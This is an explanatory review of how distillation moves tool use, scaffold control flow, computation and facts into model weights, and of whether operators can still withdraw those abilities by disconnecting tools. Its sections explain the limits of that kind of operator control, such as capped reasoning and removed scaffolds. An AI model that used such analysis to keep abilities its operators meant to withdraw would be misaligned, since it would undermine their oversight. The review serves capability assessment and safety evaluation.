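# Distilling tool use and agent scaffolds into model weights, and whether the resulting abilities can still be withdrawn

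## What tools and scaffolds supply, and how distillation moves it into weights

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, store what it has learned, and anyone who copies the model copies them too. On its own, the model only turns text or images into more text, so it needs other software to look up a price, run a program or send an email. An AI agent combines a model, tools, and a program that calls the model repeatedly until the task ends.

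Whoever runs a model with added tools or a scaffold can remove that software, and with it whatever the software made possible. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output of another, the teacher, which may have a full set of tools. The trained student can sometimes manage without the tools, which complicates withdrawing the abilities they provided. How well it manages depends on what the tools were supplying.

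### One question, one search, one calculation

*Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of asking what $100 invested in Apple shares in 2010 would have been worth by 2020. The question requires a fact and some arithmetic. A large model may recall the fact and calculate correctly, while a small one tends to invent the fact or get the arithmetic wrong. Kang and colleagues therefore gave small models a Python interpreter and retrieval, a search over a store of documents (in their experiments, a 2018 copy of Wikipedia).

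To answer this question, the model might first write that it needs Apple's share price at both dates, then write a search query. The surrounding program detects the query, runs the search and pastes the results into the model's input. Suppose the results give prices of about $7.60 and $75, adjusted for share splits. The model then writes a line of Python that multiplies 100 by 75 and divides by 7.60. The interpreter returns 986.84, and the model answers that the investment would have grown to about $987.

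*What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a tool as a function interface to a program that runs outside the model. The model generates the call and its arguments, so it contributes only text. The program that spotted the query is the scaffold, or harness. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes in the harness everything that assembles what the model reads, invokes tools, and handles checks, retries and recovery. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, the harness also stopped each run after at most five steps. Whatever a tool sends back is an observation, and the full record of reasoning, actions and observations is a trajectory.

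### What an operator can withdraw

Separability means that an operator can revoke an ability that depends on a tool by disconnecting the tool, without retraining anything. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines useful terms for this. A system's affordances are the resources and opportunities open to it, such as internet access or a code interpreter. Its absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any affordances, and its contextual capabilities are what it can do right now with those it has. If a model that can browse the web is kept offline, browsing remains an absolute capability but is not a contextual one.

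Disconnecting one tool does not always remove an ability, because another tool may supply it. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can use a web browser to reach a calculator page. An operator who removed the model's calculator but left the browser would have revoked very little. Disconnecting tools also works only when an operator controls them, and anyone with a copy of the weights can attach their own.

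Similarly, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, lists a model's ability to use tools and its access to them as separate sources of risk. Its glossary treats versions of a model with different tools as versions of the same model. An assessor who assumes the tool-free version is weaker is relying on the model's abilities being separable from its tools. If training on tool-assisted runs has strengthened the tool-free version, removing the tools restricts the model less than it used to.

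### Five things the support supplies

Wang and colleagues divide what tools do into perception (bringing in information), computation, and action on the environment. A scaffold adds control flow, and using any tool takes some skill. These five parts differ in whether they could be moved into a model's weights.

| Part | In the share-price run | Could it move into weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Control flow | Search first, calculate next, then stop | Yes, as a habit; a hard limit stays in software |
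| Skill in calling tools | A useful query, Python that runs | Yes |
| Computation | The multiplication and division | In principle, within formal limits on what a model can compute |
| Information | The two share prices | Yes, if the facts existed at training time; today's price, no |
| Power to act | None; buying the shares would need it | No, though skill at acting can |

One tool can supply several of these. Wang and colleagues give the example of SQL, a language for querying databases, in which one command takes a square root, another reads out a list of names, and a third writes a new record. A search engine both ranks documents by similarity (computation) and fetches text the model did not have (information), so it makes little sense to ask whether a model has absorbed "the search engine" as a whole.

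Distillation can move control flow into the weights, even though control flow may seem the part most tied to software. *Harness-Zero* (2026) reports on behaviours that a base model showed on certain tasks under a specialized harness but never under the comparison harness. After distillation, the model inspected a spreadsheet before editing it on all 32 tasks selected for that behaviour, and used a designated script file on 53 of 76. The base model scored zero on these tasks because of how the experimenters selected them, so it might show the behaviour occasionally in a rerun, but is unlikely to do so on all 32. Distillation cannot move enforcement into the weights. A harness can block a write until a test passes, but a model trained on such runs will only usually test first, and nothing in the weights prevents it from writing without a test.

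In *Tool-to-Self*, Cui, Dong and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways that tools such as text recognition and object detection help models that read images. A tool's benefit is computation-bound if the model's input already holds what the answer needs, so that the tool only locates, reads or transforms it. The benefit is information-bound if the tool adds something the input lacks. A vision model shrinks an image before processing it, so to test which kind of benefit a tool gave, they ran the tool on the shrunken image, scaled back up, instead of on the original. If the tool's output still led the model to the right answer, the evidence had survived the shrinking and they labelled the question computation-bound. The same operation can give either kind of benefit. Enlarging a road sign gives a computation-bound benefit if the letters are still in the model's view of the image, and an information-bound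 one if only the original file has them.

In the share-price run, the search is information-bound, and the arithmetic is computation-bound once the two prices are in the text. A developer could still train a model to remember those prices because they are old facts, but not tomorrow's closing price, which isn't known yet.

Of the things tools and scaffolds supply, only the power to act cannot be distilled into the weights. A model that knows exactly how to fill in a broker's order form cannot buy anything without a connection to a broker. Training can still move the skill into the weights, so that the model needs less help if someone restores the connection.

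### Training on a teacher's output

In its plainest form, distillation is ordinary next-token training on text that a teacher wrote. Let x be the question and y₁, y₂, … the tokens of the teacher's response. At each position the student assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its weights to lower

loss = − Σₙ log p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁).

The teacher's next token adds 2.30 to the loss if the student gave it a probability of 0.1, and 0.22 if the student gave it 0.8. Developers who can see the teacher's probabilities for all candidate tokens can train the student to match the whole distribution. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that the distribution conveys more than the single token the teacher produced. With agent trajectories, developers commonly compute the loss on the reasoning and actions but not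 on the observations.

This formula is not specific to tools. What moves into the weights depends on the difference between the teacher's input and the student's. Song and Zheng describe self-distillation, in which the teacher and student are the same model, but the teacher has extra text in its context, such as a worked solution. The student gets the question alone, and its loss falls only as its weights come to provide what the extra text gave the teacher.

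The share-price run can teach the student different things depending on which tool outputs it sees. If the student sees the search results and the interpreter's output, as the teacher did, it can lower its loss by learning to write good queries and working code. Kang and colleagues wanted small models to learn this kind of tool use instead of memorizing facts and calculations. If the developer hides the interpreter's output but still trains the student to write 986.84, skill at writing code no longer helps it produce that number. The student has to do the arithmetic or memorize this one answer, and the developer can only tell which it has done by testing it on new questions.

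### Whose mistakes the student sees

The simplest way to get training text is to record the teacher once and train on the fixed recordings. But a competent teacher rarely gets into the situations a weaker student does. Suppose the student searches for "Apple 2010" and gets back pages on that year's phones. If the teacher's query always found the prices, no recording shows what to do next. One mistake leads to unfamiliar text, which makes another mistake more likely. Song and Zheng cite a result from older work on imitation learning that if a student errs at a small rate ε in the states the teacher visits, its total extra error over T steps can, in the worst case, grow in proportion to εT². An agent that runs for ten times as many steps can then accumulate up to a hundred times as much extra error.

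In on-policy distillation, the student makes its own attempts and the teacher corrects them. *On-Policy Distillation*, by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that sells model training, compares this method and training on fixed trajectories to two ways of learning chess. Training on fixed trajectories is like watching a grandmaster, whose excellent moves come in positions a novice seldom reaches, while on-policy distillation is like having a coach grade each of your own moves. The student writes a response, the teacher computes the probability of each token in it, and training pushes the student away from tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability. An agent's state also includes observations, so if the student issues a different query, everything it reads afterwards changes.

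The gains can be large. Thinking Machines Lab cites the Qwen3 developers' results on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. A student distilled on fixed teacher text scored 55.0%. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, raised that score to 67.6% using 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% using 1,800 hours. In public reports on Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5, Fu, Huang and colleagues see a shared move towards training on the student's own attempts.

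Fixed trajectories are still useful, however. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) found that well-tuned training on them recovered the abilities of several teachers about as well as on-policy distillation did. Fixed trajectories can also teach behavior the student doesn't yet produce, which on-policy correction does badly. If a student never writes a search query, the teacher has no query to grade, so developers usually start with recorded trajectories and correct the student's own attempts afterwards.

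### Three meanings of "internalizing a tool"

Researchers use this phrase for three different results, and only one of them lets a model do without the tool.

The most modest form is learning the tools' documentation. *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (Shemla, Yakobe and colleagues, 2026) used an industrial maintenance benchmark with 23 tools, whose descriptions took up about 2,200 tokens in every prompt. It trained small models to plan tool calls without the descriptions, which cut the prompt from about 2,400 tokens to 128. On a scale from 0 to 1 for naming the right tools, an untrained model scored zero without the descriptions and 0.47 with them, while the trained model scored about 0.64 without them. Part of that lead probably comes from practice at planning, but the comparison included no trained model that kept the descriptions, so it can't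 show how much. The trained model has the tool descriptions in its weights, but it only produces a plan and still needs the tools to carry it out, so disconnecting them stops the system as completely as before.

Learning when to call a tool is a separate skill. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied models that can crop and enlarge parts of an image. They measured how often a model calls the tool separately from how often the call leads to a right answer. They also looked at 100 questions that one trained model still got wrong without having called the tool, and judged that it should have called the tool on 82 of them. Even a model that always called the tool at the right time would lose the tool's contribution if the tool were removed.

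If a model learns to do a tool's work itself, removing the tool may not remove the ability. Cui and colleagues train for this deliberately, withholding the tool more and more often and making the model write the observation the tool would have returned. Luo and colleagues distinguish learning to do the work from learning when it is needed, using the example of a stored procedure for repairing software. One student learns to carry out the repair, and another learns only which failures require the procedure. Both look equally capable while the procedure is available. If the procedure is deleted, the first student may still be able to make the repair, but the second can only recognize the problem.

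### Measuring what stays

To tell such students apart, an experimenter has to test each one with and without the tool. Ma and colleagues call the two scores tool-available and tool-free accuracy. Leaving the tool's description in the prompt and merely forbidding its use makes a model look more dependent on the tool than it is. When they did this, average accuracy was 42.6% for one model and 40.0% for another, compared with 48.4% and 53.0% when the prompt never mentioned the tool.

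A single number for what stays is the retained share:

retained share = (trained model without support − untrained model without support) ÷ (supported system − untrained model without support)

Suppose a model without a tool answers 30 of 100 questions before training. After training, it answers 80 with the tool and 70 without it. Training and the tool together added 50 points, and 40 of those remain when the tool is removed, so the retained share is 40/50 = 0.8. Withdrawing the tool now lowers the model's score by only 10 points. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting the raw scores too, and using such a fraction only when the denominator is large enough to keep it stable.

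The model also had a lot of practice on questions of this type, which helps even without a tool, so a share of 0.8 does not mean that four fifths of the gain came from the tool. Measuring the effect of practice requires a control, which is the same model trained on the same questions for the same time, with no tool at any point. If the control scores 45, practice alone accounts for 15 of the 40 retained points, and the tool accounts for at most 25. Any claim that ability moved from the tool into the weights needs this control. An operator who only wants to know what remains after disconnecting the tool can ignore it, because the model scores 70 whatever the source of its ability.

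Real controls can give less favorable results than the invented one. Ma and colleagues trained two models with the crop-and-zoom tool and again without it. When tested without the tool, the first model scored 0.636 after training with it and 0.644 after training without it. The second model scored 0.681 and 0.678. On average, training with the tool did not improve what the models could do without it.

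Cui and colleagues ran a similar control and compared the models question by question, using only questions that the starting model got wrong and a tool could put right. They counted the questions that the tool-trained model solved without tools but its tool-free twin failed. On computation-bound questions, the share peaked at about 19% during training and fell back to 14%. On information-bound questions, it stayed near 2%, which they regard as noise. This count leaves out questions on which the twin did better, so it can be well above zero even when the two models have the same average score.

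## Theoretical limits on what weights can take over

When training transfers only part of what a scaffold or tool contributes into a model's weights, a better training method might transfer the rest. That might also be impossible, because a model can do only a limited amount of computation before it answers and can store only a limited number of facts. The firmer these limits are, the more an operator can rely on removing software to withdraw an ability.

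Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) study the computational limit in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*. They prove that for one kind of search, a large class of students trained on a scaffold's records cannot match the scaffolded model on their own, assuming a conjecture that most complexity theorists believe.

### One street and a whole route

The theorem concerns directed reachability, the problem of deciding whether there is a route from one chosen point to another when points are joined by one-way links. For example, suppose six junctions, labelled A to F, are joined by one-way streets from A to B, A to C, B to D, D to B, C to E, and E to F. The problem is to decide whether a driver can get from A to F.

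A table can store the whole map, with a row and a column for every junction and a 1 wherever a street runs from the row's junction to the column's. Checking whether a street runs from C to E then takes one lookup.

Finding a route takes many lookups and some memory. A breadth-first search keeps a list of all the junctions it has reached and a list of those it reached most recently. It starts at A, checks for streets to the other five junctions, and finds B and C. It then checks for streets from B and C to the three remaining junctions and finds D and E. Finally, it checks for streets from D and E to F and finds F. That makes 13 lookups, and the answer is yes. If the last street ran from F to E instead, the third round would find nothing new and the answer would be no.

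Gai and colleagues use a map to represent reasoning. Junctions are the states a solver can be in, and streets are the valid steps between them. In the theorem, the model only answers questions about single streets, and the scaffold runs the search.

### What one pass through a model can compute

Almost all large language models are transformers, networks that put their input through a fixed number of layers for each token they produce. Complexity theorists study a similar device, the Boolean circuit, which arranges simple logic gates in layers. AC0 is the class of problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve when the number of layers stays the same however long the input gets, and the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. The street lookup is in AC0 because a few gates for each pair of junctions can check whether the question is about that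 pair and the table has a 1 there, and a single OR gate can then output 1 if any of these checks succeeds.

TC0 adds threshold gates, which switch on when the weighted sum of their inputs passes a set value, so they can count and take a majority vote. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) explains why TC0 is an upper bound for transformers. Each attention layer computes weighted averages over the input, and threshold circuits can do the necessary sums and divisions in a constant number of layers. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, TC0 therefore contains everything a transformer of fixed depth can compute in one pass, though such a transformer can't necessarily compute everything in TC0.

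The class NL limits memory instead of layers. It contains the yes-or-no problems that a machine can solve by guessing, using memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input length. The answer is yes if some sequence of guesses succeeds. One such problem is directed reachability, which means deciding whether a route exists when streets can be one-way. The machine can guess the next junction, check that a street leads there, and forget the previous one. With 1,000 junctions, it needs about 10 bits for its position and 10 more to count its steps. *Path Isolation and Reachability in Surface-Embedded Graphs* (2026) explains that directed reachability is in NL and that every other problem in NL can be turned into it.

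### The separation theorem

In the first half of their theorem, Gai and colleagues show that a scaffold using breadth-first search on a map with N junctions always gets the right answer with at most N² lookups and about 3N bits of notes. For 1,000 junctions, that is at most a million lookups and about 3,000 bits.

The second half is about a student that receives the whole map at once and has no scaffold. It may write intermediate text (a chain of thought) before its answer, but the length of that text can grow only logarithmically with the input's length. If NL is not contained in TC0, no such student of fixed depth and polynomial size answers correctly on every map.

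Suppose first that the student solves every map without writing intermediate text. For any input to a problem in NL, we can draw a map of a machine that solves the problem, with a junction for every state the machine can be in and a street for every step it can take between states. The machine can accept exactly when a route leads from its starting state to its accepting state. An AC0 circuit can draw this map, because whether a given street exists depends on at most one bit of the input. If the circuit passes the map to the student, the two together form a TC0 circuit that solves the original problem. All of NL would then be inside TC0, which contradicts the assumption. The proof needs the map to be this easy to draw, since a more powerful translation could do the hard part of the problem itself.

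A chain of thought whose length is logarithmic in the input length leaves the student in TC0, even though each new token gives it another pass through its layers. With an alphabet of four symbols and an input of 1,023, a chain of log₂(1,024) = 10 symbols has 4¹⁰ possible contents, about a million, which is 1,024². In general, the number of possible chains of this length is a fixed power of the input length, so a circuit can lay them all out side by side, identify in parallel the one the student would have written, and check whether it ends in yes. This adds two layers. Gai and colleagues take the argument from earlier work by Merrill and Sabharwal. The argument fails if the chain is as long as the input, since 4¹⁰²³ possibilities are far too many to lay out.

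No training method can get around the result, because it shows that no suitable weights exist. But its scope is narrow. It concerns maps of unlimited size, and as Altabaa and colleagues point out, a large enough model can solve a task of any fixed size by memorizing a table of answers. It also requires a correct answer on every map, so a student that failed only on contrived maps would still count as failing. Finally, logarithmic reasoning is only tens of tokens long, while current reasoning models write thousands.

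Nobody has proved that NL lies outside TC0, and other unproved hardness assumptions have recently failed. In October 2026, the blog Computational Complexity reported the refutation of three well-known ones, including the hypothesis that finding three numbers that sum to zero takes roughly n² steps. The exponent is now 1.9992 instead of 2. A conjecture about an exact running time can fail by such a small margin, but it would be far more surprising if NL fit inside TC0, because every problem that a machine can solve with very little memory would then be solvable in a constant number of parallel steps. A proof that NL lies outside TC0 doesn't seem close either. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the same blog about the related problem of P versus NP, attributes the difficulty to the need to rule out every efficient algorithm, including every possible setting of a neural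 network's weights.

In experiments, Altabaa and colleagues gave five pretrained language models a range of tasks with reasoning switched off. At the largest size they tested, at least one model could reliably tell whether a single link existed, but none could reliably tell whether a route existed, which matches the contrast in the theorem. However, TC0 correctly predicted the models' successes and failures on only 4 of 17 tasks, mostly because the models failed at tasks that TC0 circuits can do. Small transformers trained on parity (whether the number of ones is odd or even) could not fit even their training examples, although parity is in TC0. Since trained models fail at tasks well within the theoretical limit, a model's failure at route-finding may not be caused by that limit.

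### Brackets and box-pushing puzzles

Gai and colleagues ran their first experiments on two-layer transformers with 0.68 million parameters. One task was to write a string of 64 brackets, of four kinds, in which every bracket closes correctly. The other was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box onto a target, here on a walled five-by-five grid. Each task had familiar and unfamiliar problems. The unfamiliar bracket strings reversed the frequencies of the four kinds, and the unfamiliar puzzles tended to need more moves.

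One scaffold added backtracking. The model proposed a step, a verifier estimated the chance of finishing correctly before and after it, and the scaffold could retract the step if it lowered this chance. If a step cut the chance from 0.8 to 0.2, the scaffold retracted it with probability 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. The other scaffold, used only for Sokoban, was A* search, which at each stage explores the position with the lowest total of moves made and estimated distance left. The model picked two moves to consider from each position. With this scaffold, the model solved 99% of familiar puzzles and 98% of unfamiliar ones.

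Students performed far worse than teachers of the same size. Those trained from scratch on the scaffold's records did worse than the base model, which had been trained only on correct solutions. Those fine-tuned from the base model performed about as well as it did, so their retained share was near zero. Using twenty times as many records, training longer, changing the record format and adding unfamiliar puzzles each made little difference.

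The theorem can't explain the bracket result, because Altabaa and colleagues list recognizing correctly nested brackets among the problems in TC0, and the strings here were all 64 brackets long. A more ordinary explanation is that the model is too small to hold the whole procedure. The student also had to work without the verifier, which in some tests estimated a position's chances of success by having the base model complete it 1,000 times. That estimate is probably hard for a two-layer network to reproduce in a single pass.

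Larger students did better, as one would expect if limited capacity was the problem. Gai and colleagues varied the student from 0.10 million to 11.5 million parameters and kept the teacher the same. On Sokoban with backtracking, the largest students outperformed their teacher on both sets of puzzles. With A* search, the gap only narrowed, from 65 percentage points to 13.

A simpler scaffold, also tested on the bracket task, deletes the last four brackets whenever a verifier flags a mistake and has the model write them again. The student learned to request the deletion by writing a marker. The table gives results for a student trained on a mixture of records, a quarter of them from the unfamiliar distribution.

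| Accuracy on bracket strings | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 94.7% | 65.0% |
| Student, no deletions | 95.7% | 47.0% |
| Student, software deletes when it asks | 97.0% | 67.7% |
| Teacher with a perfect verifier | 99.6% | 87.3% |

Gai and colleagues consider the student to have matched its teacher on familiar strings, where there was little room for improvement. On unfamiliar strings, it kept only about an eighth of the teacher's lead, even with part of the scaffold, the software that carries out the deletions, still in place. Without that software, it did worse than the base model.

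Longer reasoning closed the gap in a third task, arithmetic modulo 11, where only the remainder after dividing by 11 counts. To work out (3 + 5) × 4, the model first replaces 3 + 5 with 8, then 8 × 4 with 10, since 32 leaves a remainder of 10. Gai and colleagues trained models on expressions with 20 operations to write out only the first L steps before answering. The scaffold sampled 16 candidates for each step and checked them against the known correct step. Without the scaffold, models that wrote few steps were far less accurate. Accuracy jumped between L = 18 and L = 19, and models that wrote at least 19 steps, almost the whole calculation, matched the scaffold on their own.

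### Branching on competition mathematics

The same paper tests a more realistic scaffold, called Branching, on the pretrained model Qwen3-1.7B with its built-in reasoning mode off. The model writes several independent solutions to a competition problem. It then reads them in groups, writes a new solution from each group, and repeats this until one solution is left. With four solutions to a group and three rounds of merging, that takes 64 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 85 calls. Gai and colleagues turned each run that ended in a correct answer into one long transcript and trained the same model to write such a transcript in a single call.

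On 500 new problems, the base model scored about 31%, the 85-call scaffold 43.6%, and the student leveled off near 36%. The retained share is

(36 − 31) ÷ (43.6 − 31) = 5 ÷ 12.6 ≈ 0.4.

With 500 problems, the student's score has a standard error of about two points, and a shift of that size could put the share as low as 0.24 or as high as 0.56. The share also favors the student, because it compares the best teacher with students trained on smaller trees. Accuracy collapsed when students trained on trees with three rounds of merging, including the 85-call tree. For the smallest trees, the student recovered most of the teacher's gain.

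Training more parameters in the same model hardly helped. Raising the rank of the LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights trained in place of the full model, gained 2.2 points, and adjusting every weight still left the student well below the teacher. A student built on the 4-billion-parameter model passed the teacher, but a larger model also starts from a higher score, so this is weaker evidence of absorption than it looks. Its retained share would have to be measured from its own untrained accuracy, and if that was already above 43.6%, there was no gap for distillation to close.

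Long records can also be an obstacle to distillation. QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model specialized in olympiad proofs, improves from 40.0% to 56.9% on a proof benchmark with its own scaffold, but uses about 22 times as many tokens. One run of that scaffold takes about 1.5 million tokens, several times more than the model can read at once. Gai and colleagues tried smaller Branching trees on QED-Nano and found no clear gain from trees of five to seven calls. A 40-call tree did help, but its records were about 1.4 million tokens long. A developer can avoid the problem by training on final answers without the search that produced them, though the student then has to work out for itself how to reach them.

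### How many facts fit in the weights

The route-finding student had the whole map in its input and only had to compute. A search tool supplies facts, and the limit on storing those is easier to derive. Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, do it by counting. A model with P parameters of b bits each can be in at most 2^(bP) different states. To be able to memorize any database of a given form, it needs a different state for each possible database. If the database lists N people, and attribute a can take Vₐ values, then

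bP ≥ N × Σₐ log₂ Vₐ.

Each invented person in their experiments had one of 7 birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations. That comes to 2.81 + 14.04 + 7.73 + 6.64 = 31.22 bits per person.

*Physics of Language Models* (2024), by Allen-Zhu and Li, found that a parameter holds about 2 bits in practice, even when it takes up 8 bits of memory. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters stores 14 billion bits, enough for the four facts about some 450 million people. Storing them for eight billion people would take about 125 billion parameters, with no capacity left for language or anything else. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reviews a newer estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, which would lower the requirement to about 70 billion parameters.

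Models need more parameters to store facts that appear rarely in training. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reports that Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. Houliston and colleagues' small models needed 8.14 parameters for each additional fact. Facts in their data average 7.8 bits, so this is slightly under 1 bit per parameter.

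Under these ceilings, a developer could plausibly replace retrieval from a fixed reference work, but not from the whole web. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 14 billion bits is more than the content of English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Storing all of Wikidata, a public database of facts, would be much harder. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) estimates that it would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes over the data, and notes that Wikidata covers only some public facts.

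A model's size does not cap the number of facts it can look up. Houliston and colleagues construct a transformer with at most eight blocks that identifies which attribute a question is about, writes a query containing the person's name, and copies out the returned value. Its size depends on the number of attributes, not the number of people. In their experiments, the model size needed for lookup stopped growing at around 1,000 facts. Below that number, models memorized the database even though they had the tool, and did badly on new databases. Training with a tool on a small, repetitive set of facts can therefore make a model less dependent on the tool, while a larger and more varied set teaches it to query.

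Developers also have a practical reason to keep facts outside the weights. When Houliston and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models to memorize up to 50,000 facts, the models' general language ability fell, most in small models. Teaching the models to query a database took fewer than 20 training steps and left their general language ability almost intact.

### Facts that no training can supply

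Capacity doesn't matter if the fact never reaches the model. Suppose someone draws a birth date at random from the 16,800 possibilities after training has ended, and the prompt contains no clue to it. The weights depend on the training data, and the answer depends on the weights and the prompt. Neither has any connection to the date, so whatever the model answers, it has a 1 in 16,800 chance of being right. In the notation of information theory, with F the fact, D the training data, X the input and Y the answer,

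I(F; Y) ≤ I(F; D, X),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. If the right-hand side is zero, so is the left, for a model of any size and for any amount of reasoning.

Real facts are rarely this isolated. When Houliston and colleagues gave members of the same invented family shared birthplaces, addresses and occupations, models needed fewer parameters to store these facts. The same regularity lets a model make a better guess about a relative absent from its training data. Similarly, yesterday's share price allows a fair estimate of today's, but not the exact figure.

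A fact can also be missing from the training text and still follow from it. The product of two large numbers may never have appeared in print, but the numbers and the rules of multiplication determine it. A calculator's benefit here is computation-bound, in the terms Cui and colleagues use for vision tools, so only the limits on computation apply.

### Whether longer reasoning or larger models escape

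The limit on computation no longer holds once the student can write at length. Altabaa and colleagues note that a transformer can in theory simulate any computation if it has enough intermediate steps. For route-finding, the student can write out the search as text, recording which junctions it has reached, which are new, and which streets it has checked. Its context then replaces the scaffold's notes. The map with six junctions needed 13 checks, which a current model can easily handle, but a map with a thousand junctions could need up to a million, and a single wrong entry can make the result wrong.

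Gai and colleagues cite a result by Mirtaheri and colleagues that one long chain of thought can solve a related problem with two-way links, while a majority vote over a great many short chains cannot. This result also assumes an unproved conjecture.

Extra layers help as well. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer can decide directed reachability if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. A few layers can work out which pairs of junctions are at most two streets apart, the next few can combine those results to cover four streets, and the next few can cover eight. Ten rounds cover any route among 1,000 junctions, and twenty cover a million. A model with several dozen layers may therefore be deep enough for fairly large maps, if it is also wide enough. Training might not find such a solution, though, since small transformers can't even learn parity.

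So the theorem gives an operator no lasting guarantee that removing a scaffold removes the ability. As models get deeper and write more, a problem has to be larger before it needs outside software. The experiments fit this pattern. A 1.7-billion-parameter model mostly absorbed the smallest Branching trees, which were of no clear use to the much stronger QED-Nano. The distilled habits in *Harness-Zero*, such as inspecting a spreadsheet before editing it, need hardly any computation, so the theorem's limit does not apply to them.

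Removing a search scaffold may reduce a model's abilities very little if the model can still reason for 100,000 tokens. The operator can also cap the length of its reasoning, but the cap, like the scaffold, is software outside the weights, so anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without it. A safety assessment that allows only short answers can also underrate what the model can do without the scaffold.

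Making a model larger doesn't weaken the limit on information in the same way. A larger model stores more facts from its training data, roughly in proportion to its size, so it needs a search tool for fewer of them. It still can't supply the contents of a private database that it never saw in training. An operator who cuts off access to the database withdraws that information as long as nobody trains the model on it or pastes it into the prompt.

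## Training on tool-using trajectories with the tools kept

A student model doesn't need to work without a search engine or an interpreter if the developer expects to keep it connected. In the usual form of agent distillation, a teacher solves problems with tools, and the student learns to use the same tools from records of that work. FireAct (2023), an early example, trained models on trajectories from several tasks and prompting methods, according to Luo and colleagues. Kang and colleagues applied the approach to much smaller students.

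### What the loss counts

A trajectory alternates between thoughts r, actions a and observations o. Kang and colleagues trained their students to lower

loss = − Σₜ log p(rₜ, aₜ | x, r₁, a₁, o₁, …, rₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁),

where x is the question and p is the probability the student assigns. Observations appear only to the right of the bar, so the student reads them but training never asks it to predict them. Developers call this masking the observations. Here is how it works on an invented trajectory for the question "What is 4,817 × 3,906?"

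| Part | Text | Counts towards the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Thought 1 | These numbers are large, so I will use Python | Yes |
| Action 1 | print(4817 * 3906) | Yes |
| Observation 1 | 18815202 | No |
| Thought and action 2 | Return 18815202 as the answer | Yes |

Suppose the student, working alone, would give the correct product a probability of one in a million. If the loss included the observation, the product would add 13.8 to it, and training would push the weights towards doing multiplication. With masking, the observation adds nothing. The loss does include the product in the last row, but by then the product is already in the student's input, so the student only has to copy it. The student still has to learn when to write code, what code to write, and what to do with the result.

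Masking doesn't keep every fact out of the weights, because the loss still includes the teacher's thoughts. If the teacher states a fact from memory instead of searching for it, the student learns to do the same.

### First thoughts and repeated attempts

When Kang and colleagues ran the teacher, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, as an agent with tools, its accuracy on the harder mathematics training problems fell to 58.4%, from 71.1% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. On HotpotQA, whose questions require two linked facts, tools raised its accuracy from 40.9% to 59.3%. The teacher's ordinary solutions tended to open with a plan, while its agent runs often went straight to a calculation.

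To get the benefit of both, the experimenters had the teacher write the first step of an ordinary solution and then continue from it as an agent. This first-thought prefix brought the teacher's accuracy on the harder problems back to 67.1%. The students never receive a prefix, but they learn from the trajectories to start in a similar way.

One test problem amounted to finding the largest factor by which a given matrix can stretch a vector. A student trained without prefixes used Python to compute the matrix's eigenvalues and answered 2. A student trained with prefixes computed the singular values, which are the right quantity, and answered 4. Python calculated correctly both times, so the answers differed only because the students chose different quantities to compute.

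The prefix could lead to wrong answers on factual questions. For example, one question was who founded the city where the founder of geometry lived. A student trained without prefixes began by searching for the founder of geometry. A student trained with them wrote "Euclid" from memory, searched for where Euclid lived, found a page about Euclid, Ohio, and answered Moses Cleaveland. Students trained with prefixes also made fewer searches overall.

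Small students often write code that doesn't run. Kang and colleagues reduce this problem with a test-time method called self-consistent action generation. At each step, the student writes eight candidate thoughts and actions. The harness runs all the actions, discards those that cause errors, and picks one that produced the most common output. This procedure is part of the harness and needs the interpreter, so none of it is in the student's weights.

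### Small agents against larger reasoning models

The students were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Kang and colleagues ran the teacher on 1,000 HotpotQA questions and 2,000 mathematics problems and kept the about 2,000 runs that ended in a correct answer. They tested the students on four factual and four mathematical benchmarks, six of which came from outside the training sets.

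For comparison, they trained other students on the teacher's written reasoning, a method called chain-of-thought distillation. Some of these students also received Wikipedia passages fetched in advance, but they couldn't search again. The table gives average accuracy across the eight benchmarks. The agents in the last column were trained on data with both prefixes and used eight candidates per step.

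| Parameters | Reasoning student | Reasoning student with passages | Untrained model with tools | Distilled agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 13.6% | 15.9% | 1.8% | 21.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 21.2% | 24.6% | 7.9% | 30.5% |
| 3 billion | 27.7% | 28.5% | 21.2% | 36.6% |
| 7 billion | 33.5% | 32.1% | 36.5% | 42.6% |

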